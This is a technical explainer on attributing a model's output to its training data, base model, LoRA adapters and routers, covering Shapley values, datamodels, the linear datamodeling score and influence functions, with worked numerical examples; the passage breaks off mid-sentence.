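# Attributing a model's output to its training data, base model, adapters and other components

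## What it means to attribute an output to a component

Attribution, in machine learning, means assigning credit for a system's output to the components that produced it. A component is anything in the system that someone could remove or replace, such as a training example, a neuron, a whole model or a small add-on to one. The result is usually a score, which is large for a component that contributed a lot, near zero for one that made little difference, and negative for one that worked against the output. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats attribution as a single problem, which is to find a function that takes an output and returns a score for every input feature, training example or internal part.

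Most of the demand for attribution is practical. A developer whose model gives a wrong answer wants to know what to fix, and the cause may be a mislabelled training example. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, used scores for the internal parts of classifiers to correct errors and to locate backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted by an attacker. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, describe uses for scores on training data: choosing what to train on, tracing a stated fact to its source, checking generated content against copyright, and pricing data so that its suppliers get paid. A score used to set payments needs different properties from one used for debugging, and treating "which part did this?" as a single question causes much confusion.

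### A base model, an adapter and a router

Suppose someone asks a system how to say "The bridge is closed" in German, and it correctly answers "Die Brücke ist gesperrt".

The system's central component is a language model, which is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Llama 2 7B, a model from Meta, has about seven billion of them. Training sets their values. The loss measures how badly the model did on an example. For a language model, it is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. The gradient gives, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Each training step moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

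Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on a very large body of general text. A pretrained model only continues the text it is given, which is not what most people want, so developers then fine-tune it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning as further training on a smaller and more specific dataset. The pretrained model that developers start from is called the base model.

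Fine-tuning all seven billion parameters for every new task takes a lot of compute. Training an adapter takes less, because it leaves the base model frozen and adjusts only a small set of added parameters. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Where the base model multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, the adapted model computes Wx + BAx. Fine-tuning learns the thin matrices A and B. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million parameters, while a rank-6 adapter for it has 49,152.

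Adapters take so little compute to train that people make them in large numbers. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,300 on the sharing site Hugging Face for one version of Llama 2 7B alone. A router chooses among them. The router in that paper turns the incoming question into a vector, finds the known tasks whose vectors are closest to it, and blends the adapters that did best on those tasks, with more weight for the closer ones. The router in the German example is simpler and picks a single adapter, trained on pairs of English and German sentences.

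Some models have a similar arrangement built in. A mixture-of-experts model contains many interchangeable subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. Developers normally train the experts and router together. A pipeline is any longer chain of components that includes the model, for example with a document search before it or a content filter after it.

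### Route, counterfactual and capability

The system's log for the German question would show that the router chose the translation adapter and that the base model ran with it. This recorded sequence of components that the input passed through is called the route. From the route, we can tell exactly which components processed the input, but not which components the output depended on or which one holds the capability the task required.

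An engineer can test whether the output depended on the adapter by switching the adapter off and running the same prompt again. If the base model also replies "Die Brücke ist gesperrt", the output would have been the same without the adapter, even though the adapter was part of the computation that produced it.

Suppose an engineer removes the adapter from a model that translates German, and the base model, trained only to continue text, responds to a translation question with four more phrasebook questions. The original output therefore depended on the adapter. But suppose the base model translates that sentence and fifty others easily once the engineer puts two worked translations before the question. Then the base model could already translate German, and the adapter trained it to respond to questions with answers.

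A different language could give a different result. If the pretraining text contained almost none of it, no prompt may get a translation out of the base model, while the model with its adapter translates well. Here the adapter brought the capability, in the sense that the base model lacks it and the combination has it. (The adapter on its own translates nothing, since BA is only a correction to W.)

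The log entry would look the same each time. It would also omit much of what the answer depended on, including every German sentence in the pretraining text, because training examples are not on the route. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that weaker kinds of evidence do not support stronger kinds of claim. It follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in separating associations (A and B go together), interventions (changing A changes B) and counterfactuals (for this particular input, changing A would have changed B). A thousand logs might show that the translation adapter and good German go together, but that could be because the router sends the adapter easy sentences, which the base model would have handled anyway.

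Capability is the hardest of these notions to define. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried" (their scare quotes). A single success is weak evidence of this. Their example is a model instructed to output 57 whatever the question, which answers 23 + 34 correctly without doing any addition. Similarly, an adapter might produce "Die Brücke ist gesperrt" only because it memorized that sentence in training. A failure can also mislead, because the prompt may be at fault. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) formalizes a similar idea, defining a capability as present when average performance over a range of questions and prompts stays well above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. It calls a capability latent if prompting or steering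 can bring it out, and absent if the model would need training to acquire it.

Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning usually teaches a model new abilities or elicits ones it already has. One common view, which *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls the Surface Alignment Hypothesis, is that fine-tuning mainly brings out what the model learned in pretraining. Its supporters point out that around a thousand examples can be enough, and that the changes show up mostly in stylistic words. But *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) found problems that the base model never solved, even at the largest number of attempts tested, and that the fine-tuned model solved at rates of up to 67.2 percent. Repeated failure is much better evidence than a single wrong answer that the base model lacked the ability, though a cleverer prompt might still have helped. *Excess Description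 Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) treats whether fine-tuning teaches or elicits as something to measure, which seems right because neither view is enough to determine in advance what a particular adapter did.

Attributing an output to a component also requires deciding what counts as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin suggest counting a feature of the setup as part of the model to the extent that it stays fixed across all evaluations. By that standard, if a company always runs its base model with the same adapter, the two together are a single model that can translate. Asking which of them holds the capability makes sense only once someone can use them separately, as people can with adapters from a public pool.

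### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary for an output if the output would not occur without it, and sufficient if adding the component produces the output. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) expresses both ideas as probabilities. The probability of necessity is the probability that the effect would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. The probability of sufficiency is the probability that the effect would have occurred if the cause had been present, given that neither occurred.

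An adapter can have a low probability of necessity and a high probability of sufficiency on the same questions. Suppose the base model alone answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and with the adapter it answers those 60 and 30 more. Of the 90 successes with the adapter, 30 would have been failures without it, so the probability of necessity is one third. Of the 40 failures without the adapter, 30 become successes with it, so the probability of sufficiency is three quarters.

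An engineer can get these figures by running every question twice. Epidemiologists and courts cannot rerun a patient's life without the exposure, so they have to work from the relative risk (RR), the rate of disease among exposed people divided by the rate among the unexposed. Tian and Pearl show that, if no outside factor distorts the comparison, the probability of necessity is at least 1 − 1/RR. For the adapter, RR is 90/60, or 1.5, which again gives one third. Courts have often required a relative risk above 2 before assigning responsibility. This is a cautious reading of "more probable than not", because the formula gives only a lower bound, and the probability of necessity can exceed one half even when RR is below 2.

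A component can be necessary for an output but not sufficient, or the reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain this with two logic gates. In an AND gate, the output needs both inputs. The German answer works this way if the base model supplies the vocabulary and the adapter supplies the habit of answering, because the answer fails without either one and neither can produce it alone. In an OR gate, one input is enough. Suppose the pool holds two equally good German adapters, and the router uses one when the other is missing. Deleting either one changes nothing, so neither is necessary, although each would be sufficient.

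This second situation is redundancy, and a test that removes one component at a time would give both adapters a score of zero even though one of them clearly produced the effect. Shapley values, which average a component's effect over many combinations of the others, are one way to divide the credit. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised network that sufficiency and necessity depend on different quantities, and that neither limits the other without further assumptions. Sufficiency also always depends on which other components are present. The German adapter, for example, is sufficient when attached to the base model it was trained for.

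### Unit, measure and replacement

The claim "the adapter contributed 40 percent" has no definite meaning until its author states what counted as a component, how the output was scored, and what replaced the component when it was removed. Joshi and colleagues similarly want interpretability researchers to state the exact quantity they are estimating and the class of interventions it is based on.

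Attributing an output to a component requires choosing what counts as one component. Shah and colleagues note that the components of the same network could be whole attention blocks, single attention heads or individual parameters. For training data, Deng and colleagues list units from the single token (a word or fragment of a word) up to an entire domain of text. With adapters, there may be no single adapter to which an answer can be attributed. *LoRAWeaver* (2026), a method for retrieving adapters from a library at the moment of use, selects adapters separately at every point where they attach. One of its setups for Llama 2 7B has 64 such points, so a single answer can involve 64 different selections.

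The choice of measure matters just as much. If the bare base model had answered "Die Brücke ist geschlossen", which is also good German, an exact-match test would show that the output depended on the adapter, but a bilingual reader would find that the adapter had made no meaningful difference. How the scores are added up can have an even larger effect. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) counted how many of one language model's 46,080 small internal units account for 90 percent of its support for a predicted token. The median was 53 when contributions for and against the token cancelled each other, and 23,971 when contributions were added by size, regardless of direction.

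The effect attributed to a component also depends on what replaces it. For a LoRA adapter, the natural replacement is the base model, which setting BA to zero recovers exactly. But a working system would seldom fall back to the base model, because its router would pick something else. Dhasade and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on 48 tasks with each task's own adapter removed, and reported the results as a percentage of that adapter's score. A single substitute reached 81.8 percent and a blend of three reached 88.4. When the router also had some labelled examples of the task, the figure rose to 92.7. The missing adapter's measured contribution was therefore about 18, 12 or 7 points.

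Parts inside a network have no such natural zero. Shah and colleagues warn that ablating (disabling) a part does not remove it, because the rest of the network still receives a value from that position, often of a kind it did not receive in training. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for the model and lists alternatives, including the part's average output and its output on another input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes using the constant that harms the model's performance least, on the grounds that any further harm comes from the replacement value rather than the loss of the part.

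How much the choice of replacement value matters depends on the question. When Oskin removed the units that carried a prediction, the prediction changed in 81 percent of cases with zeros in their place, 74 percent with averages and 75 percent with values from another input. When Oskin kept only those units and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33 percent of cases with zeros but only 3 percent with values from another input. Most of what the model writes at a given position lowers the predicted token's score, and the zeros removed that effect along with everything else.

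## Removing training data and retraining

The direct way to measure a training document's contribution to a model's output is to train the model again without the document and compare the two models. An engineer can't switch the document off and rerun the prompt, as they could with an adapter, because the document has already changed the model's parameters and is no longer a separate part of the system. Almost no one can afford to retrain a large model routinely, so researchers have developed cheaper methods that predict the result of retraining. They judge these methods mainly by retraining smaller models and checking the predictions.

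### Leave-one-out and group removal

Suppose a training set contains three documents, A, B and C. A and B both give the year a certain bridge opened, and C is a bread recipe. When asked for the year, a model answers correctly if and only if its training set included A or B. The value of training on a set of documents S, written v(S), is 1 if the resulting model answers correctly and 0 otherwise.

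The leave-one-out effect of document i is the value of the full training set D minus the value of D without i:

v(D) − v(D \ {i})

All three documents get a score of 0, C because it never mattered, and A and B because they are redundant with each other, like the two German adapters. The scores don't show that the model learned the year from A and B rather than from a recipe.

Group removal uses the same subtraction but removes several documents together. Removing both A and B has an effect of 1, although their separate effects add up to 0. It is hard to know which groups to try, because a training set of 50,000 images has about 1.25 billion pairs, and the relevant group may contain hundreds of images.

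### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied it to training data under the name Data Shapley, and Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, did so at about the same time. Both groups had in mind paying people for their data, for example patients whose records train a medical model.

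For a training set of n examples, the Shapley value of example i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the gain from adding i to S. The first is a weight, which has the effect of averaging the gains within each subset size and then averaging across sizes.

Adding document A to the empty set gains 1. Adding it to {B} gains 0 and adding it to {C} gains 1, so the average for subsets of size one is 1/2. Adding it to {B, C} gains 0. The average of 1, 1/2 and 0 is 1/2, which is A's Shapley value. B gets 1/2 by the same calculation, and C gets 0. You can also get these values by imagining the documents being added in random order. A gets the credit whenever it is added before B, which happens half the time.

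The appeal of the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- An example that never changes the value of any subset gets zero.
- Two examples that always make the same difference get the same score.
- If the value is a sum of two measures, such as accuracy on two test questions, the scores add up in the same way.
- The scores of all the examples add up to the value of the whole training set. This is the efficiency axiom.

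Leave-one-out satisfies the first three axioms, although Ghorbani and Zou, who listed only those three as conditions for a fair valuation, wrote that it fails them. Deng and colleagues describe a family of scores, called semivalues, that satisfy all three and include leave-one-out. The axiom leave-one-out breaks is efficiency, since its scores in the bridge example add up to 0 instead of 1.

Efficiency makes sense for dividing a payment, but it matters less for ranking examples. The axioms don't guarantee that a score predicts the effect of removing an example, and A's score of 1/2 doesn't predict it. They also don't stop an owner from gaining by submitting duplicates. If the owner of B submits a second copy, the three documents that give the year get 1/3 each, and the owner's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

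An exact calculation needs the value of all 2ⁿ subsets, so Ghorbani and Zou estimated it by sampling. They put the examples in random order, added them one at a time, recorded each change in the model's performance, and averaged over many orders. Once performance came close to that of a model trained on the full set, they counted the remaining changes in that order as zero.

Checking the data from the lowest Shapley value upwards found mislabelled examples sooner than leave-one-out did. On two of the three models, leave-one-out did about as well as checking at random. When 22 British health centres were valued as sources of data for predicting colon cancer, Nottingham had a clearly negative value. The proposed explanation was that age is the strongest predictor in the general population, but the Nottingham patients with and without a diagnosis did not differ significantly in age.

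### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, treated the effect of training data as something to learn from examples. They trained many models on random subsets of the data, recorded each model's output on one query, and fitted a function that predicts the output from the list of included examples. That function is a datamodel. In its linear form, it is

g(S) = β₀ + the sum of βᵢ over every example i in S

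The weight βᵢ is the attribution score of example i. Each query needs its own datamodel, but all the datamodels can be fit to data from the same collection of trained models.

The bridge example has only eight subsets, so one can fit the datamodel to all of them by least squares. The average value is 1 for subsets with A and 0.5 for subsets without it, so A gets a weight of 0.5. B gets the same weight and C gets 0. The intercept β₀ is 0.25, which makes the average prediction equal the average value of 0.75.

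| Documents in the training set | True value | Sum of Shapley values | Linear datamodel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Only one of A and B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The datamodel is off by 0.25 everywhere, because no straight line fits a value that rises from 0 to 1 with the first document and stays at 1 with the second. It correctly predicts the effect of removing both documents (1.25 − 0.25 = 1), but it predicts a drop of 0.5 for removing A alone, when the true drop is 0.

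The linear form worked far better on real data than this example suggests. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They used the linear form to predict the margin, which is how far the score for the correct class exceeds the highest score for a wrong one. On new random halves, the correlation between the predicted margin and the average margin of 100 retrained models was above 0.99.

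Ilyas and colleagues then removed chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images, a harder test because the resulting training sets looked nothing like the random halves. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was still 0.98. They also used the weights to find groups that nobody could have found by trial and error. For about half the test images, removing some 200 training images (0.4 percent of the data) made the classifier wrong, and for a fifth, removing fewer than 40 was enough. They say they have very little justification for why a linear function should predict so well.

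The size of the random subsets affects which examples get credit. Suppose each subset includes each document independently with probability α. In the bridge example, A makes a difference only when B is absent, so A's weight is 1 − α. Leave-one-out corresponds to α = 1, where B is always present and A's weight is 0. If ten documents gave the year, A would make a difference only when the other nine were all absent. Its weight would be about 0.002 at α = 0.5 and about 0.39 at α = 0.1.

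Ilyas and colleagues saw something similar with photographs. For one test image, datamodels fitted on subsets containing a tenth of the data identified a set of near-duplicates that datamodels fitted on half the data had missed. Smaller subsets are not always better, though. If a prediction depends on a few unusual images, a small subset will nearly always lack some of them, which makes it hard to tell which ones mattered.

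### The linear datamodeling score

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, turned this into a test for any attribution method. Their linear datamodeling score, or LDS, works as follows for one query:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on the query.
3. For each subset, add up the method's scores for the examples it includes. The sum is the method's prediction.
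4. Rank the subsets by actual output and by predicted output, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.

The final figure is the average over many queries. It is 1 for a method that always ranks the subsets correctly and around 0 for one whose scores are no better than random. The figure depends only on the ranking, so a wrong intercept does not affect it. Park and colleagues report that 100 to 500 retrained models give a stable average.

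With subsets of one document, the true values in the bridge example are 1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The Shapley values rank these perfectly, while the leave-one-out scores are all 0 and so give no ranking. With subsets of two documents, every subset contains A or B, so every model gives the right year and the test cannot be used to distinguish a good method from a bad one.

The same thing can happen at realistic sizes. If ten documents state a fact, a random half of the data omits all ten about once in a thousand draws, so an evaluator with 500 retrained models will probably never see one trained without the fact. *Concept-TRAK* (2025), a study of image generators, rejects LDS partly for this reason. Many attributes appear in more than half of the portraits in one standard dataset, so plenty of examples remain after half the images are removed. *Concept-TRAK* instead checks whether the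 top-ranked training images contain the attribute. That check needs no retraining, but an image can show eyeglasses without having had much effect on how the model draws them.

A sum of scores also cannot represent how examples work together. Suppose A says the bridge opened in the same year as the railway station, and B gives the year of the station. Now the model needs both documents. The Shapley values are again 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and the datamodel weights are again 0.5, 0.5 and 0, although removing A alone now makes the model lose the year the bridge opened. Only the intercept changes, and LDS ignores the intercept. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out more generally that very different functions of the training set can have the same list of scores. In its retraining experiments, linear datamodels had an LDS of 0.34 in one setting and 0.03 in another.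 It recommends using a nonlinear datamodel to predict the result for each subset directly when joint effects matter.

LDS uses random subsets, so it also provides little evidence about the deliberate removals that people usually care about. The brittleness test, which *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) uses alongside LDS, is closer to such removals. It counts how many of a method's top-ranked examples must be removed before the prediction flips.

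Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied redundancy directly in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. When they raised the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents that the attribution method TRAK ranked at the top fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. They trace much of the problem to the way such methods average over all the words in a document. But some decline is unsurprising, because each document matters less when more of them teach the same fact.

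### Randomness in retraining

Training twice on the same data seldom gives the same model, because the parameters start from random values and the examples arrive in a random order. Some training procedures also switch off random parts of the network at each step. Deng and colleagues also point to the limits of floating-point arithmetic. Chips round their results, and parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order each time, so small differences can appear even when everything else is fixed.

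Variation between training runs makes the effect of removing a single example very hard to measure. Suppose the output varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1, and removing an example shifts its average by 0.1. The difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of √(2/n). To reduce that to 0.05, half the size of the shift, an engineer needs 800 runs with the example and 800 without it.

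Noise also lowers attribution methods' test scores. If half the variance in retrained outputs is random, even a perfect predictor reaches an ordinary correlation of only about 0.71, the square root of one half. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) therefore defines LDS against the expected output, averaged over training randomness, and derives corrections for the noise that remains in a finite number of runs.

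Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that attribution should account for the randomness of training. In their account, each training run draws one model from a distribution determined by the training data, and the aim of attribution is to predict how removing an example changes that distribution. The size of the change, which they call the example's distributional influence, depends on how one compares the two distributions. One can compare their means or variances, or use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

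The choice matters because an example can affect the spread of results without affecting the average. Suppose that every model trained with a certain document gives the right answer a probability of 0.6. Without the document, half the models give it 0.2 and half give it 1. The mean is 0.6 either way, so comparing averages would miss the document's effect, which is to make the probability consistent across training runs.

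In a small curve-fitting task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the training point with the largest Wasserstein effect was not the one with the largest effect on the mean. Removing it moved the mean only modestly but made the models disagree much more. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they predicted which training images, if removed, would make an output less variable, and retraining confirmed the predictions. They point out that the ordinary LDS tests only how well a method ranks effects on the mean, and propose versions that use the other comparisons.

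Earlier studies found that influence functions, which estimate removal effects from gradients without retraining, often failed to predict the results of leave-one-out retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy", because a method can correctly predict how removal changes the distribution of outcomes across runs and still correlate poorly with individual runs. Their experiments support this for small networks. A poor leave-one-out correlation is therefore weak evidence against a method unless it is averaged over a great many runs.

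Retraining also measures the effect of data across the whole class of models that a training procedure produces, as Ilyas and colleagues stress about datamodels. But people often want to know about one particular model, such as a deployed chatbot they have a complaint about, and its answer may be partly due to a chance event in its own training. In-Run Data Shapley, a later method, scores examples within the single run that produced the model.

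### Cost and current use

Leave-one-out needs at least one new training run per example, and an exact Shapley calculation needs one for every subset. Deng and colleagues note that even with the best sampling methods for Shapley values, the number of runs grows at least in proportion to the size of the dataset. The CIFAR-10 datamodels required 300,000 classifiers, each trained on half the data. Each classifier took 17 seconds to train, or about a week in total on a machine with eight processors. Pretraining one large language model takes far more computing than training all of these classifiers.

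Even an attribution method that takes little compute to run can take a lot to test. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) reports that the usual tests require hundreds or thousands of retrainings, which makes them impractical for tuning a method's settings.

Data Shapley is still the most popular game-theoretic score, and *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) describes it as increasingly a standard tool for judging data quality, especially in healthcare. For generative models, Deng and colleagues see its future mainly in scoring larger units, such as copyright owners or whole domains of text. Ten publishers have only 1,024 possible subsets, while 50,000 images have more than 10¹⁵,⁰⁰⁰. Deng and colleagues also describe an alternative, Data Banzhaf, which gives every subset equal weight and keeps its ranking under more noise than any other semivalue.

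Some methods for choosing training data use the same idea as datamodels. RegMix, for example, trains models on different mixtures of sources and fits a function that predicts performance from the proportions. It scores whole categories of sources, such as web pages or books, so it cannot trace an answer to a single document. Another approach builds the model as an ensemble whose members train on different parts of the data. An example can then be removed without retraining by dropping the members that used it.

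People mostly use gradient-based estimates for individual examples. The best known are influence functions and TRAK, which Park and colleagues designed to approximate datamodels from a handful of trained models. TRAK matched datamodels on their benchmarks in a hundredth to a thousandth of the computing time. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) finds that treating the network as linear in its parameters adds substantial error, but that the estimates still separate highly influential examples from unimportant ones. Compressing the gradients too far can remove that separation.

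Researchers now use full retraining mainly to test such methods, on models small enough to train many times. The retrained models from the November 2026 work on noise-corrected LDS are public, so other researchers can test a new method against them without repeating the training.

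## Influence functions as estimates of removal

An influence function estimates the effect of removing a training example without retraining the model. It calculates how the finished model's parameters would respond to a tiny change in that example's weight, then scales the response up to full removal. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s and 1980s for small problems, such as one from 1980 with 24 observations and ten parameters. Koh and Liang (2017) adapted it to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, and gradient-based attribution for language models still builds on the formula they used.

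### Deriving the formula

Training looks for the parameters θ that minimize the average loss over the n training examples:

R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

Call the minimum θ*. The gradient of R is zero there, because otherwise a small step would lower the loss further. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimizes R(θ) + εL(z, θ). The minimum moves to θ* + Δ, and the gradient at the new minimum must also be zero:

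∇R(θ* + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ* + Δ) = 0

If ε is small, Δ is small too, which allows two simplifications. The gradient for z has hardly changed, so its value at θ* is close enough. The gradient of R was zero at θ* and is now roughly HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R. Each entry of H gives how fast the slope for one parameter changes as another parameter moves, so H describes the curvature of the loss. The condition becomes HΔ + ε∇L(z) = 0, and therefore

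Δ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. To get from the parameters to a query q, multiply Δ by the gradient of the query's loss. The result is the influence score:

score(z, q) = (1/n) ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The score is the estimated change in the query's loss when z is gone. A positive score means that z helped, because the model would do worse on the query without it. (Sign conventions differ. Koh and Liang's formula has a minus sign because it describes adding weight to z. Many papers also omit 1/n, which does not affect rankings.)

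The training gradient ∇L(z) is large when the model fits z badly, so outliers tend to have a lot of influence. The query gradient ∇L(q) shows which parameter changes matter for the query. H⁻¹ accounts for the rest of the training data. A single example can move the parameters a long way in directions where the average loss is nearly flat, but only a little where it rises steeply, because a large move there would make the model fit the other examples much worse.

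Koh and Liang used a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s to show what H⁻¹ contributes. Without H⁻¹, every training image of a 7 seemed to help the classifier recognize a particular 7, and every 1 seemed to hurt. With H⁻¹, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful.

They also used the scores to find the cause of an error. They trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days, after deleting most of the children from the training data, leaving four. Three of those four had been readmitted, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. Its parameters were little help in finding the cause, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child. But when they computed influence scores for one misclassified child, the four children in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as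 the next patient.

### A worked example with four numbers

Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the model is a single number θ with squared loss (θ − z)² on each data point z. The best fit is the mean, 4. Without the 10, the best fit is 2, so removing the 10 changes θ by −2.

The influence estimate uses the gradient of the loss on the 10 at θ = 4, which is 2(4 − 10) = −12. The second derivative of each squared loss is 2, so H is 2. The estimated movement is (1/4) × (1/2) × (−12) = −1.5.

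The estimate is too small because removing the 10 also removes its share of the curvature. If the 10 is given extra weight ε, θ moves by exactly 6ε/(1 + ε), but the influence function uses only the slope at ε = 0, which gives 6ε. Removing the 10 corresponds to ε = −1/4, where the exact movement is −1.5/0.75 = −2. Only three quarters of the curvature remains, so θ moves 4/3 as far as estimated. With 1,000 numbers, the same error would be about 0.1 percent.

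Park and colleagues derived TRAK from a formula that divides by a correction of this kind and would give exactly −2 here. They left the correction out because it made little difference in practice.

Removing a group increases the error. The estimates for removing the 3 and the 10 separately are +0.25 and −1.5, which add up to −1.25. The mean of the two remaining numbers is 1.5, so the true change is −2.5, twice the estimate.

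Using the estimated movement of θ to predict the change in a query's loss adds another approximation. Suppose the query is the number 5. Its loss at θ = 4 is 1 and its gradient is −2, so the 10 gets a score of (−2) × (−1.5) = 3. After real retraining without the 10, the loss is (2 − 5)² = 9, a rise of 8. The score has the right sign, since the 10 did help the fit at 5, but it is far too low, partly because it underestimates the movement of θ and partly because it treats the query's loss as linear in θ.

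### Why neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training has reached it, and that the curvature there is positive in every direction. These assumptions hold for the four numbers and for logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters. Koh and Liang found that predicted and actual changes matched closely for a logistic regression model of this kind with 7,840 parameters.

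Neural networks usually meet none of these conditions. A network with more parameters than training examples can fit its data equally well in many ways, so the loss is flat in some directions and H has no inverse. Developers also tend to stop training early, to save compute or avoid overfitting. The gradient of R is then nonzero, but the derivation requires it to be zero. The curvature at such a point can also be negative, and dividing by it then reverses the sign of the estimate. *Under the Influence* (2026) gives these as the reasons the classical formula does not strictly apply to language models.

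Koh and Liang tested a small image network (2,616 parameters) that had not converged, and the correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86. But they retrained it from its existing parameters each time, which is a more favourable test than starting from random ones. Later comparisons with retraining from scratch found much weaker agreement, and in 2020 Basu, Pope and Feizi called influence functions in deep learning "fragile".

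### Damping and the proximal Bregman response function

The standard remedy for flat directions is damping, which adds a small number λ to the curvature in every direction, so that (H + λI)⁻¹ replaces H⁻¹. In a direction with a curvature of 0.001, the undamped formula multiplies the gradient by 1,000, and damping with λ = 0.1 reduces that factor to about 10. The same damping hardly changes the factor in a direction with a curvature of 10.

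Damping also changes what the formula estimates, because it is equivalent to adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ*‖² for moving away from the trained parameters. In the four-number example, λ = 2 would double the effective curvature and halve the estimated movement to −0.75. That is a reasonable estimate of how far θ would move if something were holding it near 4, but a poor estimate of how far retraining would move it.

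To handle negative curvature, researchers replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, which comes from treating the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters and keeping only the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. For the usual losses, G never has negative curvature, so G + λI has an inverse for any positive λ.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what the formula estimates after these changes. They call it the proximal Bregman response function. For removing z from a model with trained parameters θˢ, it is the θ that minimizes

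(1/n) Σ D(new prediction on zᵢ, trained model's prediction on zᵢ) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

D is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far apart two predictions are. For squared loss, it is the squared difference. The first term keeps the model's predictions on the training data close to what they were, the second raises the loss on z, and the third keeps the parameters close to θˢ. The procedure therefore edits the existing model to undo the effect of z while changing as little else as possible.

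The difference from retraining is easiest to see when training has stopped early. Suppose fitting the four numbers stopped at θ = 5. Retraining fully without the 10 gives θ = 2, a change of −3, but continuing to train on all four numbers would have changed θ by −1 anyway. The proximal Bregman response, with no damping, is a change of −1.67, and the influence estimate is −1.25. Bae and colleagues regard the effect of the extra training as a nuisance and say that influence functions are arguably more useful than retraining in this respect.

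"If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?" splits the gap between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. Three arise because the two methods answer different questions: retraining starts from random parameters, has no penalty for moving away from the trained model, and includes the effect of further training. The other two are errors from the linear approximation and from inverting the curvature matrix only approximately. The first three parts dominated in every neural network tested.

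Across five networks trained on handwritten digits, influence estimates had a correlation of 0.81 to 0.99 with the proximal Bregman response function, but only −0.55 to 0.45 with the effects of retraining from scratch. Some of the mismatch with retraining may be the kind of training noise Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe, since each comparison removed only one randomly chosen example. For one network, LeNet, the rank correlation with the response function was only 0.52, so estimates that fit the size of the effects well did not always rank them well.

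*Steering by Influence* (2026), which uses influence scores to weight data for steering a model, describes the damped Gauss-Newton formula as the exact influence for this new objective. The formula is exact for a tiny change in an example's weight, but estimating the effect of removing the example still requires the same straight-line extrapolation.

An influence score therefore describes a local edit to one model, such as a deployed chatbot. It is much weaker evidence about whether the chatbot would have learned to translate German without certain documents, because it might have learned this from other data in a different training run. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, similarly expect the method to miss large reorganizations of a network during training.

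### From thousands of parameters to 52 billion

The Hessian of a model with seven billion parameters has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so nobody can store it, let alone invert it. Koh and Liang avoided the problem by computing H⁻¹∇L(q) directly, since a computer can multiply H by a vector in about the time it takes to compute a gradient. One of their procedures starts from a vector v and repeats the step

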